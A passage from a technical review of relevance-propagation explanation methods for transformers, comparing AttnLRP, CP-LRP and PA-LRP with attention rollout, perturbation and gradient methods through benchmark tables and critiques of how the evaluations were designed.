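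For both types, the embedding and the position together receive all of R(z_i). Relevance is therefore lost only if the explanation continues past z_i to the word embedding or the pixels and ignores the positional branch. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, Bakish and colleagues found that positions held 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

Rotary encodings, which LLaMA models use, act inside every attention layer. The model rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between tokens. If T_i is the rotation matrix for position i, the rotated query is q̃_i = T_i·q_i, and the rotated key k̃_i has the same form. AttnLRP treats T_i as a constant and passes all the relevance to the query and key. PA-LRP treats it as a second factor and gives it half:

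R(T_i) = ½·R(q̃_i) + ½·R(k̃_i)

Whether a position should receive this share of relevance depends on the question. The position is fixed when we ask which words matter in a given sentence, but it can change when we ask what would happen if the words were in a different order.

Another encoding, ALiBi, adds a term to each logit that depends on the distance i − j between two tokens. PA-LRP divides the term's relevance between i and −j, and the problem of small denominators returns. For tokens 100 and 99, a relevance of 1 becomes 100 and −99, while for tokens 2 and 1 it becomes 2 and −1, although the distance is the same. (The published formula omits the second minus sign, without which the shares do not even add up.)

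PA-LRP doesn't restore strict conservation either. Bakish and colleagues prove conservation for rotary encodings assuming that the underlying rules already conserve relevance, but AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't. Their final score also drops negative values, so the token scores may not add up to the output.

The paper gives a theoretical example in which earlier rules assign zero relevance to every token although only position matters. The example uses one ALiBi head whose query, key and value weights are all zero, and every token has the same value vector b. However, the calculation leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights sum to one and the head outputs b whatever the positions are, so zero relevance for every token would be correct.

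### Experiments with positional relevance

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a version that kept only the positional relevance. They fine-tuned LLaMa models to classify film reviews, and used LLaMa 3-8B without fine-tuning for multiple-choice questions and next-word prediction. The table shows their generation test, scored with Ali and colleagues' AUAC (higher is better) and AU-MSE (lower is better) measures.

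| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | AUAC | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | AU-MSE | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews | AUAC | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | AU-MSE | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice | AUAC | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | AU-MSE | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, next word | AUAC | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
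| | AU-MSE | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in every row, though the AUAC gains are small. The largest improvement that Bakish and colleagues report, 51.41% in AU-MSE on Tiny-LLaMa, corresponds to the positions-only version, while the full method improves by 39%. In the pruning test on the same model, PA-LRP is slightly worse than AttnLRP, with an AU-MSE of 4.082 versus 4.030.

Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that positional relevance carries an important signal. But under the rotary rule, it is half of the relevance that AttnLRP already assigns to each token's queries and keys. The gain could therefore have little to do with position and come from recording query and key relevance in every layer and dropping negative values.

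Bakish and colleagues' ablation on LLaMa 2-7B fits this explanation. Without the separate sinks for each layer, AUAC falls from 0.796 to 0.759 and AU-MSE rises from 6.521 to 7.124. In the pruning test, the reduced version scores 0.758 and 7.158, compared with 0.777 and 6.548 for AttnLRP. It is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures, even though it still gives relevance to positions. They report no version of AttnLRP that collects query and key relevance in the same way, which would be the most informative control.

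The image experiments used three sizes of DeiT on ImageNet. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, PA-LRP raised the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class from 43.8 to 50.1 for Tiny, from 50.7 to 53.5 for Small and from 52.2 to 55.0 for Base. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, PA-LRP was worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. PA-LRP's overlap with human outlines of the object was 1.3 to 3.1 points higher.

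PA-LRP's heatmaps cover more of the object, which may explain all of these results. A broad map keeps the whole object intact while the background is removed, and it overlaps well with an outline, but it can be less precise about which patches matter most. AttnLRP was the only competing method in all these tests, and there does not seem to be an independent replication yet.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

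The most useful experiment for the softmax would change only the treatment of the remainder, for example by comparing AttnLRP's rule with the averaged-derivative rule, which leaves only the 1/N in the bias. The difference should be largest in heads that put almost all their attention on one token. If faithfulness doesn't improve there, the missing relevance matters for percentages but hardly for rankings. A separate test of equal sharing together with the positive-only rule would show whether the original translation method is unstable in large language models.

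To test positional relevance in a model with rotary encodings, an experimenter can keep every word and change only the position numbers that determine the rotations. Masking tokens doesn't isolate the effect of position, because it removes a word and its position together. If positional relevance measures the effect of position, it should predict how the output changes under the new position numbers better than AttnLRP's query and key relevance from the same layers does.

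## How propagation compares with attention maps and perturbation methods

Unlike attention maps and perturbation methods, LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. The extra work is worthwhile only if LRP explains predictions better or faster. Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with both alternatives, and with gradient methods and CP-LRP, on language models and vision transformers.

### The rival methods and the test

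AtMan weakens the attention to one token in every layer, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for each token. As Achtibat and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the token's attention logits by 1 − p, where p is a suppression factor. This raises negative logits, so the token can get more attention instead of less. With p = 0.7, for example, a logit of −2 becomes −0.6.

KernelSHAP divides an image into segments, blanks out many random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model's coefficients estimate the segments' Shapley values. Integrated Gradients also runs the network on altered inputs, but it averages the gradients of the output at those inputs.

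The main measure is the area between the two perturbation curves. Each curve's area is the average of the explained logit over all removal steps. A score of 5 means the logit was on average 5 higher when the least relevant inputs were removed first than when the most relevant were.

For text, Achtibat and colleagues ran LLaMa 2-7b on 4,000 randomly selected samples. In the Wikipedia task, the model reads the first 512 tokens of an article and predicts the next one. For the IMDB film reviews, they froze the model and added a linear layer, which they trained to classify sentiment with 93% accuracy. The image test used 3,200 photographs from ImageNet.

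They tuned settings for several of the competing methods on part of the data: SmoothGrad's noise level, AtMan's suppression factor, and the share of outlying attention weights that the rollout methods discard. For KernelSHAP, they masked segments by setting them to 0.5, because 0 gave lower scores. They left out Transformer attribution, the older method of Chefer and colleagues, because it was numerically unstable in preliminary experiments.

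### Next-word prediction and film reviews

| Method | Wikipedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 2.01 | −0.82 |
| AtMan | 3.31 | −0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 |
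| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |

AttnLRP scores highest on both tasks. On Wikipedia, gradient-weighted rollout comes second, ahead of CP-LRP, even though it uses only attention matrices and their gradients.

Each score is based on two curves, which Achtibat and colleagues measured by adding tokens to an empty input. On Wikipedia, when the most relevant tokens are added first, the average logit is 9.08 for AttnLRP and 8.79 for gradient-weighted rollout. When the least relevant are added first, the averages are −1.85 and −1.00, and lower is better. About three quarters of AttnLRP's lead therefore comes from the bottom of the ranking, where it places tokens that count against the predicted word. Gradient-weighted rollout cannot identify such tokens. A user who only wants to know which words support a prediction would gain little from AttnLRP on this task. On IMDB, the bottom of the ranking accounts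 for about 60% of the lead.

Plain rollout does much worse than a random order on Wikipedia. This fits its bias toward the first tokens in decoders, since the next word in an article usually depends more on recent text. AtMan does no better than random on the film reviews (the appendix of the AttnLRP paper gives −0.05 instead of −0.20, which does not change this). The reason may be that the verdict usually appears several times in a review, so weakening one word changes little.

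AttnLRP scores higher than CP-LRP partly because of its rule for gated feed-forward blocks. On IMDB, AttnLRP's attention rules raise the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and its rule for gated blocks raises it to 2.50.

### Finding the answer in a passage

Achtibat and colleagues also used SQuAD v2, the reading questions from the earlier Mixtral test, with passages of up to about 4,000 tokens. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly. The first measure is how often the most relevant token lies in the marked answer. The second is the overlap between the marked answer and the tokens with positive relevance, as a share of all tokens in either.

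| Method | Mixtral 8x7b, top token | Mixtral 8x7b, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | .05 | .10 | .02 | .08 |
| Integrated Gradients | .68 | .44 | .10 | .16 |
| Grad-CAM | .82 | .72 | .81 | .70 |
| AtMan | .86 | .83 | .88 | .80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | .91 | .40 | .94 | .53 |
| CP-LRP | .50 | .40 | .91 | .83 |
| AttnLRP | .96 | .72 | .94 | .84 |

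Other methods match or beat AttnLRP on some measures. On Mixtral, AtMan has a better overlap than AttnLRP, .83 against .72. On Flan-T5-XL, gradient-weighted rollout finds the answer as often as AttnLRP, and CP-LRP is close behind on both measures. Flan-T5-XL has ordinary feed-forward blocks and no routers, so CP-LRP is missing fewer of the rules it needs there than on Mixtral.

These scores measure plausibility, which is whether an explanation matches what a person would expect. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the marked answer and little else. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not entirely accurate.

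In one of Achtibat and colleagues' own examples, Mixtral is given a passage about the Normans and answers that Normandy is in France. AttnLRP gives the most relevance to "France" and CP-LRP to "Normandy", so CP-LRP fails the test. But "Normandy" determines which country is the correct answer, and a model of this size could probably locate Normandy without the passage. In another example, the question is how much dust the wind blows out of the Sahara each year. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both highlight the correct number most strongly, but also assign relevance to other quantities in the text. They suspect that the model compares these quantities to distinguish similar questions. If so, the overlap score penalizes the faithful explanation and favors AtMan's sparser maps.

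### The gamma rule in vision transformers

On images, the choice of rule for ordinary linear layers matters far more than the choice of rule for attention.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
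| AtMan | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raises CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP then adds only 0.13. With the epsilon rule everywhere, AttnLRP scores 2.79, which is 0.26 more than CP-LRP. The gamma rule therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of the total gain, whichever change is made first. On the two larger models, the gamma rule adds about 2 points, and AttnLRP's attention rules add 0.20 and 0.07.

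Gradients in deep image models are noisy. The derivative with respect to a pixel can change sign between two nearly identical images, even if the output hardly changes. Researchers call this gradient shattering. The epsilon rule has the same noise as Gradient × Input, and the gamma rule reduces it by dampening contributions that oppose a neuron's output.

The separate curves show that the noise mainly affects the bottom of the ranking. When pixels are perturbed in random order, the average logit is 4.71. CP-LRP with the epsilon rule lowers this to 2.45 when the most relevant pixels are perturbed first, so it finds important pixels. But when the least relevant are perturbed first, the average is 4.98, barely better than random. The gamma rule changes the two figures to 1.53 and 7.59, so it mainly helps identify the pixels that do not matter.

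Achtibat and colleagues suspect that language models lack this noise because text is discrete. SmoothGrad averages gradients to remove noise, but it scores −0.04 on ViT-B-16 and does not solve the problem.

To choose the rules, they divided the model's linear layers into four types: convolutions, the attention module's input projections, its output projection and all other linear layers. They then searched over the epsilon rule, the gamma rule and two other rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. Based on the search, they kept the epsilon rule for the attention projections and used the gamma rule for the convolutions and other linear layers. The selected settings were the same for both larger models.

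The search for LRP's settings used the same kind of perturbation test that later ranked the methods, and it covered more options than the searches for the other methods. This gave LRP an advantage, but probably not enough to explain a gain of 2 to 3.5 points on three models. Without tuning, CP-LRP with the epsilon rule scores lower than KernelSHAP on two of the three models. KernelSHAP takes far more computation, but a user with a new vision model and no time to tune γ might still prefer it.

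### What a removal test measures

Achtibat and colleagues set removed inputs to zero, but a zero vector is not the embedding of any word in LLaMa 2, and a photograph with thousands of scattered black pixels does not resemble one from ImageNet. The logit may therefore fall because the model lost evidence or because the input became strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict standard, that a removal test is valid only if training prepared the model for such altered inputs. Neither the LLaMa 2 test nor the ImageNet test meets it. But every method is tested on the same kind of altered input, so a large difference between two methods still gives information about their rankings.

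The value that replaces removed pixels can change how explanation methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacement values on a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations. It tested two common measures: Deletion, which removes the most relevant pixels first, and Insertion, which adds them first to an empty image. Deletion depended so much on the replacement value that the paper describes it as unreliable, and Insertion was slightly unstable.

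This result is relevant to the AttnLRP comparison. Adding the most relevant pixels first produces the same images as removing the least relevant first, in reverse order. The area between the two perturbation curves is therefore the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. On ViT-B-16, AttnLRP leads plain rollout by 4.88 points, and 3.39 of these come from the Deletion score. Combining the two curves makes the measure less dependent on the replacement value, but Achtibat and colleagues tested only zero as that value.

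Resolution also affects the image results. Achtibat and colleagues removed individual pixels, whereas AtMan and rollout score whole patches. Removing the pixels that AtMan ranks highest lowers the logit less than removing pixels in random order (the average logit is 5.57 versus 4.71). This is probably because random removal damages every patch a little, while removal by patch score deletes whole patches and leaves the others intact. LRP scores individual pixels, so it can also damage many patches at once. Part of its lead over attention maps may come from this rather than from identifying the relevant regions more accurately.

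*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) avoids this difference by removing whole patches. On ImageNet, rollout scores .27, an LRP baseline .34, and BiCAM, the method the paper proposes, .38. In a two-class test on VOC photographs, rollout drops to .15 and LRP rises to .40, which is consistent with rollout producing the same map for every class. These scores do not show how AttnLRP would perform, because the table labels the baseline only as LRP and the choice of rules can more than double an LRP score.

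Perturbation curves also do not account for the size of the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes LDS, which measures whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different parts of a text. LDS would be a better test for LRP, because LRP's relevances are meant to be shares of the output.

Some newer tests do use the size of the scores, by removing more information from tokens with lower scores. This creates a different problem, because a method that gives every token a high score removes very little. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for it by making every method keep the same expected amount of the input.

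### Newer language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They proposed neither method, but they had already chosen AttnLRP for their main study because of its published results. They examined errors by Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. For each error, they found the first wrong token and a better alternative, and explained the difference between their logits.

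On 60 randomly chosen errors, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong one.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call the difference between the two LRP methods marginal and write that either would have served their purpose. The gap is much smaller than on LLaMa 2, even though Qwen3 also has gated feed-forward blocks. The test may be too easy to separate the methods, since masking one or two tokens was usually enough to remove the error. Without a random baseline, it is also hard to know how many errors would disappear after masking two random tokens.

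In one example, a model was asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but it used a comma anyway. The plain gradient highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods highlighted the prohibition, including the words "not allowed" and "commas". The LRP maps were therefore more useful for finding the instruction the model failed to follow.

The 60 errors include some from the tool-use benchmark, whose prompts average 12,374 tokens, so LRP can handle prompts of that length. But the results combine all four benchmarks, so we can't tell whether LRP is equally faithful on long prompts. Tan and colleagues also kept only errors for which a single replacement token led the model to a correct answer (17% to 41% of errors, depending on the benchmark). Errors with a more diffuse cause could be harder to explain.

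The most informative results for attention maps on newer models come from *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Its method, LTP, passes the output direction of the predicted word backward through the model. LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and by default gives values a weight of one half and queries and keys a quarter each, the same factors by which AttnLRP scales Gradient × Input in a single head. The paper's main comparison does not include AttnLRP, but the two methods are similar enough that LTP's results reasonably indicate how AttnLRP would perform.

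The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual sentences, SQuAD v2 and film reviews. The score below is the area under the curve of the correct word's probability when only the most relevant tokens remain, minus the area when those tokens are missing. A higher score is better.

| Method | Factual sentences | SQuAD v2 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
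| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Mean attention, which averages the last token's attention weights, almost matches LTP on SQuAD v2. When the answer is in one place, the model attends to it, so a raw attention map is enough to find it. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, LTP scores more than twice as high as mean attention. Rollout is worse than mean attention on all three tasks, so multiplying attention matrices across layers seems to do more harm than good in this decoder. These results come from LTP's designers, Jantsch and colleagues, who replaced removed tokens with zero vectors, so the earlier concerns about unusual inputs apply here too.

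*Noiser* (2025) compares perturbation methods with attention and gradients, but includes no LRP method. On the LongRA task with Llama 3-8B, occlusion scores 4.22, Integrated Gradients 3.72 and rollout 1.23. The paper's new method, which adds bounded noise to the input, scores 5.16. On the WikiBio task with the same model, Integrated Gradients scores 0.69, below rollout at 0.88, so a ranking from one text task may not hold for another.

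### Newer tests on vision transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compares 13 existing methods on 1,000 images and eight image models. AttnLRP ran on only one of the models, ViT-B/16. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside a rectangle around the object. The sensitivity score measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, so a lower score means a more stable heatmap.

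| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .93 | 1.94 |
| LIME | .87 | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | .85 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | .83 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | .76 | 1.00 |
| RISE | .73 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | .64 | 1.11 |
| Attention rollout | .64 | 0.09 |

LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images, and RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the output it produces. AttnLRP is in the upper half of this table but not at the top. Rollout's maps are the most stable, but in the pointing game they locate objects hardly better than a random point, which scores .61. The pointing game is an easy test because the rectangles around the objects are large and usually central. Like the overlap with human outlines, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

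Two details of the setup could put AttnLRP at a disadvantage. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of all relevance scores, so the highest-ranked pixel may be strong evidence against the class. They also describe using AttnLRP's softmax rule and equal split, with the epsilon rule for the attention projections. If they did not use the gamma rule in the other linear layers, they tested a much weaker version than the one that scored 6.19.

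Grad-CAM's high score also conflicts with its result of 0.27 on ViT-B-16 in the AttnLRP paper. The two studies measured different things and used different versions of Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the token vectors entering the last block, while Achtibat and colleagues weighted the last attention map. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM beat gradient-weighted rollout in removal tests on four types of vision transformer, using blood-cell and breast ultrasound images. Chefer and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet with the attention-map version. Grad-CAM results on transformers are therefore comparable only if the studies apply it to the same layer.

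Perturbation methods were more practical in this benchmark because they ran on all eight models. Nishankar and colleagues left AttnLRP out for six of the seven transformers, including the widely used Swin, because LXT has no rules for their attention modules. Some of these gaps look easy to fill. Swin computes ordinary softmax attention within small windows of the image, so the existing product and softmax rules should work there. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form, which would need a new derivation.

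## Whether relevance should reach queries and keys

CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, so it gives no relevance to queries and keys. AttnLRP sends half of each head's relevance to the attention weights, and part of this half reaches the queries and keys. Many comparisons of the two methods also change the rules for other layers, so they cannot show which treatment of attention is better. The few experiments that come closer to isolating attention have conflicting results.

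### Two ways to remove a token

The worked example with one attention head illustrates what these experiments compare. The first two rows of the table give how far the head's output falls from 1.25 when an experimenter removes something, and the last two give the relevance scores.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of deletion | 2.25 | −0.75 | – |
| Effect of setting to zero | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
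| CP-LRP | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.90 | −0.125 | 0.154 |

Both methods rank token 1 above token 2, which agrees with both kinds of removal. Deleting token 2 has a third of the effect of deleting token 1, with the opposite sign, so the true ratio is −0.33. The ratio of the two scores is −0.17 for CP-LRP and −0.14 for AttnLRP, so CP-LRP is slightly closer. Setting a token's key and value to zero instead gives a true ratio of −0.14, which AttnLRP matches almost exactly. AttnLRP also assigns the query some relevance for its effect, although much less than 0.75.

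The example of one head with two tokens shows that the result can depend on how the experimenter removes a token, though it doesn't establish what happens in a real model. Deleting a token removes it from the softmax, whereas a token with a key of zero has a logit of 0 and still draws attention away from the others. When Achtibat and colleagues removed words from LLaMa 2, they set the embeddings to zero, which also makes the keys and values zero in the first layer. Other experimenters delete tokens through the attention mask.

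### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods, both developed by other researchers, on BERT. BERT's feed-forward blocks have no gates or routers, so the comparison mostly isolates attention.

They used two 12-layer BERT sentiment classifiers, one trained on single sentences (SST) and the other on whole film reviews (IMDB). For each text, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then correlated these leave-one-out (LOO) values with each method's relevance scores and averaged the correlations over all texts. They also measured the perturbation score. Higher is better in every column.

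| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Perturbation score, SST | Perturbation score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −.05 | .00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | .08 | .04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | .22 | .25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | .52 | .26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| LOO itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with LOO much better than AttnLRP does. On IMDB, the two methods agree with LOO almost equally well. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated evidence, which would make the effect of removing a single word harder to predict.

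The perturbation score gives a different ranking. AttnLRP scores slightly higher on SST, and CP-LRP does on IMDB. LOO itself scores below both methods, and less than half as high on IMDB. A method can therefore agree better with LOO without ranking tokens better for cumulative removal. One likely reason is that LOO misses evidence that several words share. The two tests also differ in scale on IMDB, where You and colleagues removed tokens in blocks of 16 for the perturbation curves but one at a time for LOO.

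The separate curves on SST suggest that CP-LRP and LOO are both worse than AttnLRP at finding the words that the prediction depends on most, but better at finding those it depends on least. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the average logit is 0.05 for AttnLRP, 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for LOO, and lower is better. When the least relevant are removed first, the averages are 0.88, 1.00 and 1.11, and higher is better.

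The way You et al. rescaled the scores could also have lowered AttnLRP's correlation. They divided each text's scores by their sum so that they added up to one. If the sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and of the correlation. This may affect AttnLRP more than CP-LRP because AttnLRP's softmax rule can move the sum further from the logit. A rank correlation on the original scores would avoid the problem.

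### Constant weights in some layers only

You and colleagues then mixed the two methods, holding attention weights constant in some layers and using AttnLRP's attention rules in the others. They tried single layers, groups starting from the first layer, and groups ending with the last.

| Layers with constant weights | Correlation with LOO, SST | Perturbation score, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Perturbation score, IMDB |
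|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | .22 | 0.83 | .25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | .29 | 0.82 | .29 | 6.37 |
| 11 and 12 | .26 | 0.86 | .20 | 6.67 |
| 10 to 12 | .38 | 0.86 | .21 | 6.72 |
| 7 to 12 | .55 | 0.77 | .26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | .52 | 0.98 | .26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | .52 | 0.79 | .26 | 6.75 |

On SST, nearly all of the improvement in correlation comes from the second half of the network. Holding the weights constant in layers 7 to 12 gives the highest correlation, .55, compared with .52 when they are constant in every layer. Layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer, raising the correlation from .22 to .32. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most damage in middle and late layers, and that AttnLRP's rules may be more useful in early ones. The difference between .55 and .52 is too small to support the second conclusion by itself.

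The IMDB results do not fit this pattern. Constant weights in the last two layers lower the correlation from .25 to .20 but improve the perturbation score from 6.36 to 6.67, so whether they are better than AttnLRP's rules in these layers depends on the metric.

The ablation also shows that the perturbation score is unstable on SST. It ranges from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on which single layer is changed. It is 0.98 when layers 2 to 12 are changed, but 0.79 when the first layer is changed as well. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP on SST is therefore not good evidence for either method. The much larger gap in correlation, 0.22 against 0.52, is harder to dismiss.

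### Two proposed causes

You et al. propose two reasons why the softmax rule could reduce agreement with LOO. One is that when all logits are equal, the softmax returns equal weights, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that contributed nothing. This objection applies to strict rules that share the softmax's constant term among its inputs, but not to AttnLRP, which gives no relevance to a logit of zero and gives equal nonzero logits relevances that sum to zero.

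Their other proposed cause is the linear approximation. When logits are large but similar, attention is spread evenly, and the derivatives at that point may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely. The worked example shows how misleading the scores can become. If both logits are −10, the weights are 0.5 each and the output is 0.5.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deletion | 1.5 | −1.5 |
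| CP-LRP | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| AttnLRP, both logits −10 | −1.375 | 1.625 |
| AttnLRP, both logits 10 | 2.375 | −2.125 |

AttnLRP gives both tokens relevance of the wrong sign when the logits are −10 and the correct sign when they are 10, even though the weights, the output and the effects of deletion are the same in both cases. This happens because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, but AttnLRP's rule multiplies by that number.

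The negative score for token 1 means that its key, at its present value, keeps the output low. If the key shrank to zero, the token's logit would rise from −10 to 0, the token would draw nearly all the attention, and the output would rise to almost 2. But a heatmap reader usually wants to know whether the word supports the prediction, and token 1 does. You et al. report flatter attention in several of BERT's middle and late layers, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure how often large common logits distort the scores.

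Their comparison also doesn't isolate the softmax as cleanly as they suggest, because switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule but also doubles the relevance that goes to the values. The equal split between weights and values has a weakness too. They prove that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

You et al. acknowledge several limits. They tested only one pretrained architecture, BERT, their masked inputs may be unlike the training data, and they did not try other rules for attention. Both of their text tasks are sentiment classification, where the value vectors of opinion words carry most of the evidence, so a rule that ignores queries and keys should do comparatively well.

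### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement. Their dataset has about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a present-tense verb and one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, a model has to ignore "cabinet" and use "keys" to choose "are" over "is". A parser marked the subject of each verb, which a good explanation should identify as the evidence for the verb's form. The subject is a single token in 85% to 97% of the sentences, depending on the model's tokenizer.

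They scored only the sentences for which the model chose the correct verb form, 92% to 97% of the total. GPT-2 and Llama 3 read the text up to the verb, about 11 tokens on average. BERT reads the whole sentence with the verb hidden, about 30 tokens. The table shows how often the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
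|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .08 | .08 | .28 | .28 | .24 | .24 |
| Gradient × Input | .29 | .21 | .26 | .32 | .37 | .38 |
| Gradient | .78 | .56 | .59 | .58 | .28 | .28 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | .87 | .89 | .69 | .61 |
| CP-LRP | .69 | .56 | .74 | .82 | .69 | .75 |
| AttnLRP | .78 | .64 | .71 | .78 | .88 | .89 |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. The best method on GPT-2 is ALTI-Logit, which, like CP-LRP, holds attention weights constant. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT because BERT normalizes after each block instead of before it.

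One of their three other measures, the reciprocal rank of the subject (1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second), gives similar results, although the plain gradient beats AttnLRP on BERT-base, .72 to .71. The share of positive relevance that falls on the subject is also highest for AttnLRP on BERT and Llama 3. On GPT-2, it is highest for CP-LRP, at .37 for the small model and .41 for XL, just ahead of ALTI-Logit.

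The last measure checks the sign of each token's relevance, which should be positive for the subject and zero or negative for every other token. Gradient × Input scores between .50 and .61, and every other method does worse than the random baseline of .50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is flawed, because words other than the subject can legitimately support the correct verb form.

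They have no explanation for the reversal on GPT-2. The negative logits that sometimes flip the signs of GPT-2's heatmaps are an unlikely cause, because taking the difference between two logits cancels any offset they share. One possible cause is the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text, which BERT and Llama 3 add to the input but GPT-2 normally doesn't. In the heatmaps that Arras and colleagues show for Llama 3, ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to the start token. Achtibat and colleagues saw CP-LRP do the same in the Mount Everest example, where AttnLRP did not. If methods with constant weights rank a special token in the top two, they would lose on BERT and Llama 3 but not on GPT-2. Leaving these tokens out of the ranking would test this.

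Part of the gap on Llama 3 probably comes from its gated feed-forward blocks rather than from attention, since the two methods also treat those blocks differently. The four BERT and GPT-2 models in the table have no such gates, so they best isolate the effect of attention. AttnLRP leads by .09 and .08 on two of them and trails by .03 and .04 on the other two, compared with leads of .19 and .14 on Llama 3.

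Arras and colleagues work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, and two of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, co-authored the AttnLRP paper. The GPT-2 result goes against their own method, so bias in its favour is less of a worry. The parser's labels are the same for every method, so labelling errors should not favour one over another.

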